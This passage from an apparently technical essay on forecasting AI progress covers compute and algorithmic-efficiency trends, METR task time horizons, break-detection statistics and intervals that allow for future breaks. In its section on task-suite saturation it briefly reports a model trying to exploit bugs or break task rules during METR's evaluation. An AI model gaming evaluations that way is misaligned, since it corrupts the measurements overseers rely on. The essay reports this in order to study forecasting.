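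Selecting the model that used the least compute at each capability level, as MIRI's author did, also makes the trend sensitive to errors, because a model whose compute is badly underestimated will look exceptionally efficient and set the trend. Early versions of the analysis gave about 200-fold growth a year because a couple of compute estimates were wrong. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the estimates ranged from about 1.2-fold to 19,000-fold a year, and went far higher with Grok 4 included. The author replied that leaving out the two models the critic thought most misleading only lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold, and that most slopes remained well above 3-fold.

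The author and the critic then made similar forecasts. The author predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would match the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released a year earlier, with a twentieth of its compute. The critic predicted about a thirteenth. The author's 80% interval extended a factor of ten in either direction, and the critic's was about 60% as wide on the log scale.

### Steps or smooth progress?

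A constant yearly variance works when progress comes from many small improvements. If most progress comes from a few large ones, a short record can be very misleading.

At least three advances in language models may have been large steps in algorithmic progress. The first is the transformer, a network design from 2017 that replaced designs such as the LSTM, which read text one word at a time. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of average progress. The second is compute-optimal training, often called Chinchilla scaling after a 2022 model. Its developers found that earlier models had too many parameters for the amount of data, and correcting this reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4. The third is the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before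 answering. Epoch AI puts the early gain at roughly 10-fold on some science and mathematics benchmarks, although these models also cost more to run. A forecast that extended the trend in capability scores in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores.

The 2024 study also tested whether the rate of progress changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. It found evidence of a change only in 2017, with faster progress afterwards, but the researchers warned that the test could easily miss smaller changes.

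Suppose that efficiency doubles in an ordinary year with a volatility of 0.2, and that an innovation that multiplies efficiency by ten arrives at random about once every five years. A five-year window has a 37% chance of containing no such innovation. A forecaster using that window would calculate a 95% interval for the next five years that extends a factor of about 6 above and below the central forecast. There is a 63% chance of at least one innovation in those five years, and one would usually push the outcome above the interval. The variance of this process still grows in proportion to τ, but its long-run volatility is about 1.05, five times the volatility in a window without an innovation.

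Gundlach and colleagues found that progress was even more concentrated. In their reconstruction, the switches to transformers and to compute-optimal training account for 88% of the gain on the log scale, while most other innovations reduce the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5. However, the gains from these two switches grow with the amount of compute used. At about 10^16 FLOP, all the innovations they considered may together reduce the compute needed by only a factor of 20, but at the scale of 2023 models they reduce it by a factor of 3,360.

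A single invention can look like smooth progress for years, as long as developers keep increasing compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the advantage of modern transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year without any further inventions, while their advantage over ordinary transformers does not grow. If compute growth halved on the log scale, the advantage over LSTMs would grow by only 28% a year. Such an invention therefore raises the drift of measured efficiency, which falls again if compute growth later slows.

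This result depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used under 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude less than the models the researchers applied the results to. Epoch AI also thinks that better data, which the experiments did not test, explains much of the progress.

### Adding the two inputs

Effective compute is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

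ln(effective compute) = ln(training compute) + ln(algorithmic efficiency)

The drifts add, and so do any breaks in them. The yearly variance of the total is

K_c² + K_a² + 2ρK_cK_a

where K_c and K_a are the volatilities of compute and efficiency and ρ is the correlation between their shocks. With volatilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and known drifts, the 95% interval at five years extends a factor of 13 either way if the shocks are independent. It extends a factor of 21 if their correlation is 0.5, and only 7 if it is −0.5. Positive correlation is plausible because investment pays for both chips and research. Negative correlation could arise if developers work harder on efficiency when compute is scarce.

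Measurement error also creates a negative correlation between the estimates of compute and efficiency. If a researcher overestimates a model's compute by a factor of two, the model appears half as efficient, and the two errors cancel in the sum. Adding the variances of the two estimates as if they were independent counts this error twice, even though it doesn't affect the sum.

Dividing both sides of the 2025 study's scoring formula by k gives ln C + b/k = score/k, so the log of effective compute is a rescaled capability score. The frontier score rose by about 0.55 a year, which implies that effective compute grew 26-fold a year with the average k, 16-fold with the value from Llama 2 and 98-fold with the value from Llama 3.1. All three figures describe the same improvement in capability, so any of them can be used to forecast capability. The choice of k cancels out as long as the same value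 is used to convert the result back.

The choice of k matters once compute growth breaks from its trend. If compute growth fell from 5-fold to 2.2-fold a year while b kept rising at the same rate, the score would grow about 18% more slowly with the Llama 3.1 value of k and 29% more slowly with the Llama 2 value.

### If compute growth halves

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows roughly 2- to 6-fold a year. Training compute grows about 5-fold a year, so effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 10-fold as a deliberately conservative estimate.

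In this example, compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Just after the forecast is made, the growth rate of compute halves on the log scale, so its doubling time doubles. The table shows the median outcome after five years and the coverage of the interval that extends a factor of 13 either way.

| Scenario | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Below the old trend by a factor of | Coverage |
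|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 15-fold | 760,000-fold | 1 | 95% |
| Compute growth halves, algorithmic progress continues | 6.7-fold | 14,000-fold | 56 | 13% |
| Both halve | 3.9-fold | 870-fold | 870 | under 0.1% |

Algorithmic progress could slow too, because researchers need compute to test new ideas and some innovations save more compute at larger scale. A correlation of 0.5 between yearly shocks would raise the coverage to only 27% in the second row and about 1% in the third, because it widens the interval around the old trend without moving the forecast towards the new one.

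### Task time horizons under a compute slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how such a break would affect the task time horizon, a measure of AI capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines this horizon as the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

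In their model, the task time horizon Y depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency A improves through experiments:

Y = f(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

C is training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, λ is the return to experiments, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast on the log scale. Assuming that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, they get

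growth of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) · growth of research compute

where γ is the percentage increase in Y from 1% more training compute. They infer that γ is constant because Y and compute both grew at steady rates. Halving compute growth therefore halves growth in the task time horizon, as in the scenario where both inputs slow.

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which imply slower growth from about 2028. This slowdown delays a task time horizon of one month from 2029 to 2033. If models must succeed 80% of the time, the horizon arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer under this stricter standard because models have further to go when the slowdown begins.

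The proportional relationship is the most doubtful part. Compute and the task time horizon both grew steadily throughout the period, so the data contain no evidence of what happens when compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The expected straight line on log scales fitted well, with an R² of 0.91, but they did not consider two families decisive. The comparison also tests only the effect of training compute, not whether less experimental compute slows algorithmic progress.

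Recent progress may not fit the assumption of steady growth either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites METR's finding that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024. In a 2026 post, Epoch AI also observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. Epoch AI's observation is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because total research compute can grow even when the largest training runs do not.

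The model also assumes that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic research. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research and speed up progress without more compute. If human labour is added to the model and keeps growing at its previous rate, halving compute growth reduces growth in the task time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Automated researchers could weaken the link between compute growth and time-horizon growth much more if experiments did not limit their progress.

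Other changes to the model make the delays longer. The family comparison showed some levelling off among the largest models, and allowing for it delays the arrival of a one-week task time horizon by seven years instead of two. The published projections have no prediction interval, and the model's estimate of algorithmic progress, 3.5-fold a year, has a 95% interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. The dates are best read as consequences of one compute scenario, to which a forecaster would still have to assign a probability.

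## Can a break in AI capability trends be recognised while it is happening?

AI capability appears to have improved faster since about 2024 on both METR's task time horizon and Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Forecasters need to know whether such a change is real in time to revise their forecasts. If shocks to progress are permanent, as the drift model assumes, recognising a break in these series takes years. Some researchers have reported breaks within months, but their tests assume that models scatter independently around a smooth trend.

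### How long a new drift takes to show

Suppose a forecaster knows the old drift and the date on which it may have changed. The average of the k changes since that date estimates the new drift with a standard error of K/√k. A change in drift of size δ equals two standard errors after

k = (2K/δ)²

periods, which is four periods for a change as large as the volatility and 16 for one half as large. Even then, the estimate is as likely to fall short of two standard errors as to exceed them. For a change as large as the volatility, an 80% chance of exceeding them takes about eight periods.

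The same formula, apart from rounding, gives the forecast horizon at which a new break cuts coverage to about half. Forecasts made just before a break have therefore begun to fail by the time a forecaster can expect to recognise the break.

In practice the forecaster must also estimate the old drift. With m changes before the break and k after it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of K√(1/k + 1/m). A break is even harder to recognise when its date is unknown, because a run of lucky years somewhere in a long series will look like a break. Searching the middle 70% of a long series for a change in its average raises the usual 5% threshold from about two standard errors to about three. The table gives the approximate number of periods needed after the break.

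| Size of the change in drift | Old drift and date known | Old drift estimated from 20 changes, date known | Old drift estimated from 20 changes, date searched for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the volatility | 16 | 80 | never |
| Equal to the volatility | 4 | 5 | 17 |
| Twice the volatility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The smallest change never stands out in the last column because the error in the estimate of the old drift is enough on its own to hide it. As with any drift estimate, more frequent data would not shorten these times.

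### The Chow test

The usual test for a break at a known date is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. The forecaster fits one line to the whole series, then fits separate lines before and after the date, and compares how closely they follow the data:

F = [(S₁ − S₂)/p] / [S₂/(n − 2p)]

Here S₁ is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, S₂ is the total around the two lines, n is the number of observations, and p is the number of parameters in each line (two, for a level and a slope). Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks the size of the improvement. A large F means the improvement is bigger than chance would normally produce.

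If the date of the break is unknown, the forecaster calculates F at every possible date and takes the largest value, often called sup-F. Sup-F needs a higher threshold, because the largest of many values tends to be large even without a break. The test needs a few observations on each side of the date, so it can't find a break that has only just happened.

The test assumes that departures from the line are independent. A random walk makes long swings around the line, and a second line can closely follow one of these swings, so the test reports breaks far too often. Testing the average change instead of the slope of the levels avoids this problem but brings back the long waits in the table.

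### METR's task time horizon

In February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, had a task time horizon of about 60 minutes. Until then, the best models' task time horizons had doubled about every 207 days. Continuing at that rate for the 346 days until the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 gives

60 × 2^(346/207) ≈ 190 minutes

METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, 3.8 times the forecast. It first published a figure of about 14.5 hours, but corrected its statistical fitting on 3 March 2026, according to the update log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

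Whether a drift interval would have covered this depends on the volatility of the earlier data. METR's values for leading models rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 9 seconds in 2020, 36 seconds in 2022, 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 9 minutes that November and 60 minutes in February 2025. The gaps between these models range from eight months to almost two years. Over a gap of d years, a random walk has an expected change of µd and a variance of K²d, so the forecaster divides each squared surprise by the length of its gap:

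K̂² = sum of [(change − µ̂d)² / d] / (number of changes − 1)

This gives a volatility of about 0.57 a year. With five changes over six years, the full 95% interval for February 2026 runs from 36 minutes to 17 hours, a factor of 5.3 either side of the forecast. It contains both the corrected and the original value for Opus 4.6. An interval that treats the drift and volatility as known runs from about 1 hour to 9.5 hours and contains neither value.

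Under the full interval, only about one outcome in 20 should be as high as Opus 4.6, so a forecaster using it would have been surprised but need not have concluded that the trend had broken. This calculation uses only five changes, and most of the volatility comes from slow growth between 2020 and 2022 followed by the jump to GPT-4.

Some of the volatility may also be measurement error. In a METR note on the limits of the measure, one of its main authors put the usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction. If these are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, they account for roughly 70% of the estimated variance. The errors are partly shared between models, so the true proportion is probably smaller.

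METR suggested that the doubling time shortened from seven months to four in 2024. This would be a change in drift of about 0.86 a year, or 1.5 times the volatility. The change would take 1.8 years to reach two standard errors if the old drift were known exactly, and 2.8 years if it were estimated from five years of data. In the second case, a break in early 2024 would become recognisable in late 2026.

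Methods that assume a smooth trend give much narrower intervals. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimated a recent doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, which clearly excludes seven. But if the shocks are permanent and have a volatility of 0.57, two years of data with the same central estimate give an interval of 3.0 to 7.3 months.

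The starting date also matters. When METR (2026) released a revised task suite called Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Both figures predate the March correction. The time horizon would grow about 7-fold in a year at the first rate and 17-fold at the second.

### Records at irregular dates

METR's trend follows the best models at each date, and new records come at irregular intervals. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was released in November 2025. Only 14 of the 81 months between those two releases brought a new record. The record did not change in the other 67, so monthly changes do not resemble draws from a normal distribution with constant variance.

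Counting each new record as one period doesn't solve the problem. The first three gaps between records averaged 496 days, and the last eleven averaged 89. With a steady doubling time of 207 days, the average step would have shrunk from 5.3-fold to 1.3-fold just because releases became more frequent. A forecaster who ignored the dates would mistake this for a large slowdown.

Scaling the variance by the length of the gap, as in the volatility estimate above, is better but still makes short gaps look far too volatile, because measurement error does not shrink with the gap. With METR's usual error bars and independent errors, measurement error adds about nine times as much variance to a one-month change as true shocks with a volatility of 0.57 do.

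Using only record-setting models also biases the series upward, because a model is more likely to set a record if METR happens to overestimate its time horizon. A constant bias would raise the level of the series without changing its slope. But METR's error bars have widened as models approached the limit of what its tasks can measure. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The bias may have grown as the error bars widened, adding some apparent acceleration.

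A long gap is equally hard to interpret. If records arrive at random once every three months on average, about one gap in seven lasts six months or more, so half a year without a record would be weak evidence of a slowdown. METR also doesn't test every leading model. It warns readers not to treat its tracker as complete, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a measurement.

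### The break in Epoch AI's index

Ho and colleagues built the combined capability score that also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date on a different scale. To look for an acceleration, they fitted a line with one bend to the leading models' scores and estimated the bend's date from the data. In the best fit, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 a year in April 2024. This 1.95-fold increase was just below the 2-fold threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration.

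The threshold applies to the ratio of the slopes and does not account for their uncertainty, so Ho and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration had little effect on detection time.

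In artificial data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the series. If a forecaster initially gives a doubling of the rate a 20% chance, and the method always detects a real doubling, a detection raises that probability only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

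The break can be detected in two to three months because capability in the artificial data follows an exact straight line before and after it. Only the benchmark scores are noisy, so a few models are enough to reveal the new slope. If real capability is also subject to permanent shocks, a few unusually good models in a row can look like an acceleration, and the false alarm rate would probably be higher than 38%.

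The timing agrees with METR's series. Ho and colleagues use a fitted formula to relate their score to the task time horizon. With this formula, the two slopes correspond to doubling times of about 6.4 and 3.3 months, close to the change from seven months to four that METR suggested. However, the two series cover many of the same models, so a few exceptional models in 2024 would have raised both. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for a lasting break than agreement between two independent measures would be.

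### One curve or two lines?

The faster growth might be part of a single accelerating curve, in which case there was no break at any particular date. Moss compared four shapes for the growth of ability on METR's newer data: a straight line on the log scale, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four predicted left-out observations about equally well, but they gave very different dates for future task time horizons. The table shows mean dates with 95% intervals for the first three. The curve that levels off almost never reached either threshold.

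| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

The mean date for 125 years differs by two and a half years between the straight line and the quadratic, but the straight line's own interval extends only a little over a year either way. Each interval assumes that its trend's shape is correct, so none includes uncertainty about the shape, which is the largest source. Moss adds that the intervals are also too narrow because the analysis treats the time each task takes a human as exactly known.

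After adding the models from before mid-2024, Moss found a visible kink that a single smooth curve fit poorly, although the different curve shapes scored about the same overall. Moss did not fit two separate lines. In the comments, a METR researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the period since 2019. The evidence therefore favours some acceleration, but it isn't enough to tell whether the change was sudden or gradual.

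### A temporary gain or a coming plateau

The recent acceleration may also be temporary. The online post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about 10-fold a year, compared with 3-fold before 2024, and predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Developers could increase this training very quickly while it used little of their compute, but they can't increase it as quickly once it takes a sizable share. If growth fell back to 3-fold a year after one more year, a two-year forecast that assumed 10-fold annual growth throughout would be too high by a factor of 3.3.

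Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that a plateau fits the data as well as exponential growth does. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's values, and its steepest point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

This comparison depends on the scale, because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon. In minutes, a 10% error on a model with a task time horizon of 160 minutes counts as much as a 16-minute error on GPT-4, whose horizon was about 5 minutes. The most recent models therefore largely determine the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

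Later measurements contradict the simple S-curve. Such a curve is steepest at half its ceiling, and GPT-5 had a task time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes two months after the supposed steepest point. The ceiling would therefore be less than twice GPT-5's horizon, which is about five hours, or about seven on METR's newer suite, where GPT-5 scored 214 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, which is above both ceilings.

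Ge and colleagues also proposed multiplying two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. The reasoning curve was steepest on 6 June 2026. They expected the combined curve to stay close to METR's old trend until about July 2026 and then level off. It was already too low by February, but growth could still level off later. They did not offer it as a rigorous forecast, and they thought another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning could prevent a plateau.

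### Could the scale itself create a break?

A task time horizon expresses AI ability in human working time, but equal proportional increases in the horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, and found difficulty nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes but close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Raising the task time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are 10-fold increases.

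If ability improved at a constant rate, the task time horizon would rise quickly through the flat region and more slowly after it. Leading models crossed that region between 2023 and late 2024, so the scale could account for some of the apparent acceleration in 2024. The scale can't explain the rise from 60 minutes to 12 hours over the following year, which happened entirely above the flat region. Epoch AI's index, which doesn't use human task times, also has an estimated break in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

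Errors in the human times for the longest tasks could matter more for 2025. METR had no successful human attempts for most of its longer tasks and relied on estimates of their length. According to its note on limitations, METR's Tom Cunningham warned that systematic errors in these estimates could make METR misjudge the acceleration in 2025. If the long tasks were really half as long as estimated, Opus 4.6 would have a task time horizon of about 6 hours, 1.9 times the old trend's forecast instead of 3.8 times.

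### After the task suite reached its limit

METR can't reliably measure a model's time horizon if the model succeeds at nearly all the tasks in the test suite. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks estimated to take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even this suite nearly saturated. In May, METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

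Leading models were at 12 hours in February 2026 and would have passed the 16-hour limit by early May with a doubling time of either four or seven months, so a large acceleration or slowdown in the summer would not have changed the chart. A forecaster who mistook the limit for a measurement and recorded 16 hours for September would calculate a doubling time of 17 months since February and infer a severe slowdown. Forecasting models should treat values recorded at the limit only as lower bounds.

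Cheating by models made later measurements even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit bugs or break the rules of a task. METR used a separate set of five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

In November, METR extended its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, which is evidence against a plateau by mid-2026, but the models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement.

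Joining scores from a new task suite to scores from an old one can create an artificial break in the trend. GPT-5 scored 137 minutes on METR's first suite and 214 on the second, a difference equal to more than four months of growth on the old trend. Forecasters need to measure the same models on both suites and remove this jump before testing for a change in drift.

Benchmark indices also cover the period after METR's limit, but their estimates of any acceleration differ. A Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that progress on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a much larger change at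 Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes it as saying that the company's version of the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The Anthropic estimate includes unreleased models, which helped to distinguish a change in drift from a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the data from public models alone could fit a one-off jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress afterwards. But the newer internal models continued the faster growth. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually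 slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. Benchmark gains may carry over poorly to real work. But OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If they chose harder ones, the success rate would understate the improvement.

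### How the break date affects the interval

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a break found by a formal search over dates. Its benchmark measures how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks. The main score, the compute multiplier, is the computation the best human expert needed to reach a given result divided by the computation the model needed. A score of 2 means the model needed half as much computation as the expert.

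They fitted trends to 17 leading models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. They calculated the Chow F statistic at each release date with at least three models on either side. The largest value was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. To get a p-value, they resampled the residuals around a single line to create 3,000 series with no break, and found the largest F in each. Fewer than one in 1,000 of these series had an F of 26.5 or more.

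Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant break in the same runs when they scored models by their final results, regardless of the computation used. The largest F statistic was 7.2, again on 11 December 2025. This would have been significant at the 1% level if the date had been chosen in advance, but the p-value was 0.12 after allowing for the search over dates. If shocks to progress are permanent, even the break in the compute multiplier is less certain than its p-value suggests, because resampling the residuals treats those residuals as independent.

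The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and has doubled every 3.0 months since. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the uncertainty by resampling tasks and runs 1,000 times. The break fell on 11 December in only 48% of the samples and on the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%. Choosing the break date again in each sample gives a wider interval than fixing it in advance.

| Treatment of the break date | 95% interval for the doubling time | Equivalent growth per year |
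|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 11 December 2025 | 2.3 to 4.8 months | 6-fold to 37-fold |
| Chosen again in every sample | 1.7 to 5.0 months | 5-fold to 130-fold |

Uncertainty about the break's date widens the interval for annual growth by about 70% on the log scale. Most of the extra width is at the upper end, because a later break leaves fewer models and a shorter period from which to estimate the new slope. Dropping the two newest models changed the median estimate only slightly, but lowered the share of samples with a significant break to 82%, compared with at least 91% in the other checks.

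Even the wider interval describes only the average growth rate since the break. Every sample contains the same 17 models, so the resampling measures how the estimate varies with the tasks and runs, but not how it would have varied if developers had released better or worse models.

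## How can an interval be built to allow for future breaks?

A forecaster may need years to recognise a break, so an interval for a distant date has to allow for breaks that have not happened yet. Forecasters have four main ways of dealing with breaks, and the extra width has a different source in each.

| Method | How it works | Data needed | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter or weighted windows | recent changes count more in the drift estimate | one series | theoretical results on forecast error | a noisier drift estimate and no allowance for new breaks |
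| Random future breaks | extra variance for changes of drift after the forecast | the rate and typical size of breaks | better interest-rate forecasts at long horizons | very wide intervals at long horizons |
| Named scenarios | a weighted mixture of several possible paths | judgement about the paths and their probabilities | very little | results that depend on the chosen weights |
| Past forecast errors | a width set by the size of earlier misses | dozens of past errors | good coverage on long economic series | slow reaction to a break, and too few errors in short series |

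### Shorter and weighted windows

Suppose the drift changed by δ exactly k periods ago and the forecaster averages the latest w changes, where w is at least k. The expected squared error of the drift estimate is

δ²(1 − k/w)² + K²/w

The left-hand term is the squared bias from including changes with the old drift, and it grows with the window. The right-hand term is the variance from random shocks, and it shrinks. Pesaran and Timmermann studied this trade-off for regression models in general. In the drift model, the error is smallest at

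w = k / (1 − K²/(2δ²k))

The best window is always longer than the time since the break, so a forecaster who knew the date of the break should still use some earlier data. If the drift changed by half the volatility four years ago, the best window is eight years, and its expected squared error is a quarter lower than that of a four-year window. If the same change happened two years ago, the error keeps falling as the window grows, so the forecaster should use all the data. If the drift changed by twice the volatility four years ago, the best window is barely longer than four years.

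In practice, forecasters know neither the size of the break nor its date. In *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, a review of methods for estimating break dates, Casini and Perron (2018) report that the usual confidence intervals contain the true date too rarely when the break is small. An alternative has more accurate coverage, but its interval for the date can span the whole sample. In an earlier paper, *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, Pesaran and Timmermann propose adding up errors backwards from the latest observation until the running total signals a break. The best window in that paper also depends on the break's size and how long ago it happened.

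Exponential weights let a forecaster estimate drift without knowing when a break occurred. If each annual change gets 20% less weight than the one after it, the drift estimate has the same variance as a plain average of the last nine changes. Two years after a break, 64% of the weight is still on changes from before it, compared with 78% for the nine-change average.

None of these methods allows for future breaks, because the forecaster still extends the new estimate at a constant rate. If volatility is known, cutting the window from 20 changes to five does make a ten-year interval 41% wider on the log scale, but the extra width depends on past volatility rather than on how often or how much drift tends to change. A technology with a smooth past therefore still gets a narrow interval.

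The cost of sequencing a genome shows the limit of this approach. On the log scale, its average annual fall from 2007 to 2011 was more than twice the fall in any of the previous six years, so any weighted average of the earlier changes would have been less than half the later rate.

### Adding random future breaks

A forecaster can instead assume that breaks will keep arriving at random. Let λ be the average number of breaks per year, and let each break change the drift by an amount with mean zero and variance ω². A break of size δ that comes s years after the forecast moves the outcome at horizon τ by δ(τ − s), which has a variance of ω²(τ − s)². The expected number of breaks in a short interval ds is λ ds. Adding up the contributions from every possible date gives

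added variance = λω² ∫₀^τ (τ − s)² ds = λω²τ³/3

Doubling the horizon doubles the variance from ordinary shocks but multiplies the variance from breaks by eight.

The table gives an example with a volatility of 0.2, one break every ten years on average (λ = 0.1) and a typical break as large as the volatility (ω = 0.2). It assumes the forecaster knows the present drift and the volatility. The last column also assumes that break sizes follow a normal distribution.

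| Years ahead | Standard deviation without breaks | Standard deviation with breaks | 95% interval with breaks, factor either way | Coverage of a 95% interval that ignores breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 3.3 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.32 | 13 | 75% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 3.39 | 760 | 52% |

Breaks add little variance to the forecast in the first few years. At about 5.5 years they contribute as much variance as the shocks, and by 20 years they make the forecast almost useless.

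The distribution of outcomes is no longer normal. There is a 37% chance that no break arrives in ten years, so many outcomes stay close to the old trend, while a few end up very far from it. An interval of ±1.96 standard deviations still covers about 94% of outcomes at ten years, so the normal approximation is accurate enough for a 95% interval. It would be less accurate for a 99.9% interval.

The formula depends only on the product λω², so one large break per generation adds as much variance as many small ones per decade if the product is the same. As breaks become smaller and more frequent with the product fixed, the drift approaches a random walk whose variance grows by λω² a year. A forecaster who cannot decide between rare large breaks and constant small ones can therefore use the same variance for both, although the rare breaks produce heavier tails.

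If breaks have been arriving in the past at the same rate, the present drift is also harder to estimate, because some of the changes in the window are out of date. For a window of m years, this adds about λω²m/3 to the variance of the drift estimate. The full variance of the forecast error becomes

K²τ + τ²(K²/m + λω²m/3) + λω²τ³/3

The best window is now K√(3/λω²), or 5.5 years in the example. Allowing for uncertainty in the present drift widens the ten-year interval from a factor of 13 either way to a factor of 33. Exponential weights that fall by about 27% with each year of age do slightly better than a plain average.

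*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) estimates the break process from the series itself. It divides the past into regimes and assumes that the parameters of every regime, past or future, come from one common distribution. The sizes and durations of past regimes then inform simulations that allow new breaks during the forecast period and average over uncertainty about the common distribution. On US Treasury bill rates, the method forecast better than methods that ignore breaks, particularly at long horizons, where the τ³ term predicts the largest difference. However, a single interest-rate series is limited evidence for technologies.

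### Where the break rate could come from

A short series contains almost no information about how often breaks occur. If a forecaster sees two clear breaks in 20 years, a 95% confidence interval for the break rate λ runs from about 0.01 to 0.36 a year. The variance added for future breaks is proportional to λ, so it is about 30 times larger at the top of that interval than at the bottom. If breaks occur once a decade on average, 22% of 15-year series contain none.

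Future breaks are easier to allow for in mortality forecasting than in technology forecasting because national death records can cover more than a century, and Sweden's begin in 1751. Some actuaries use trend-change models, in which the speed at which death rates fall occasionally changes, and simulated futures include further changes. If a 150-year record contained 15 breaks, the interval for λ, the expected number of breaks per year, would run only from about 0.06 to 0.16. An actuary could also estimate the break process from the early part of such a record and check the resulting intervals against the rest, which a 20-year technology series is too short to allow.

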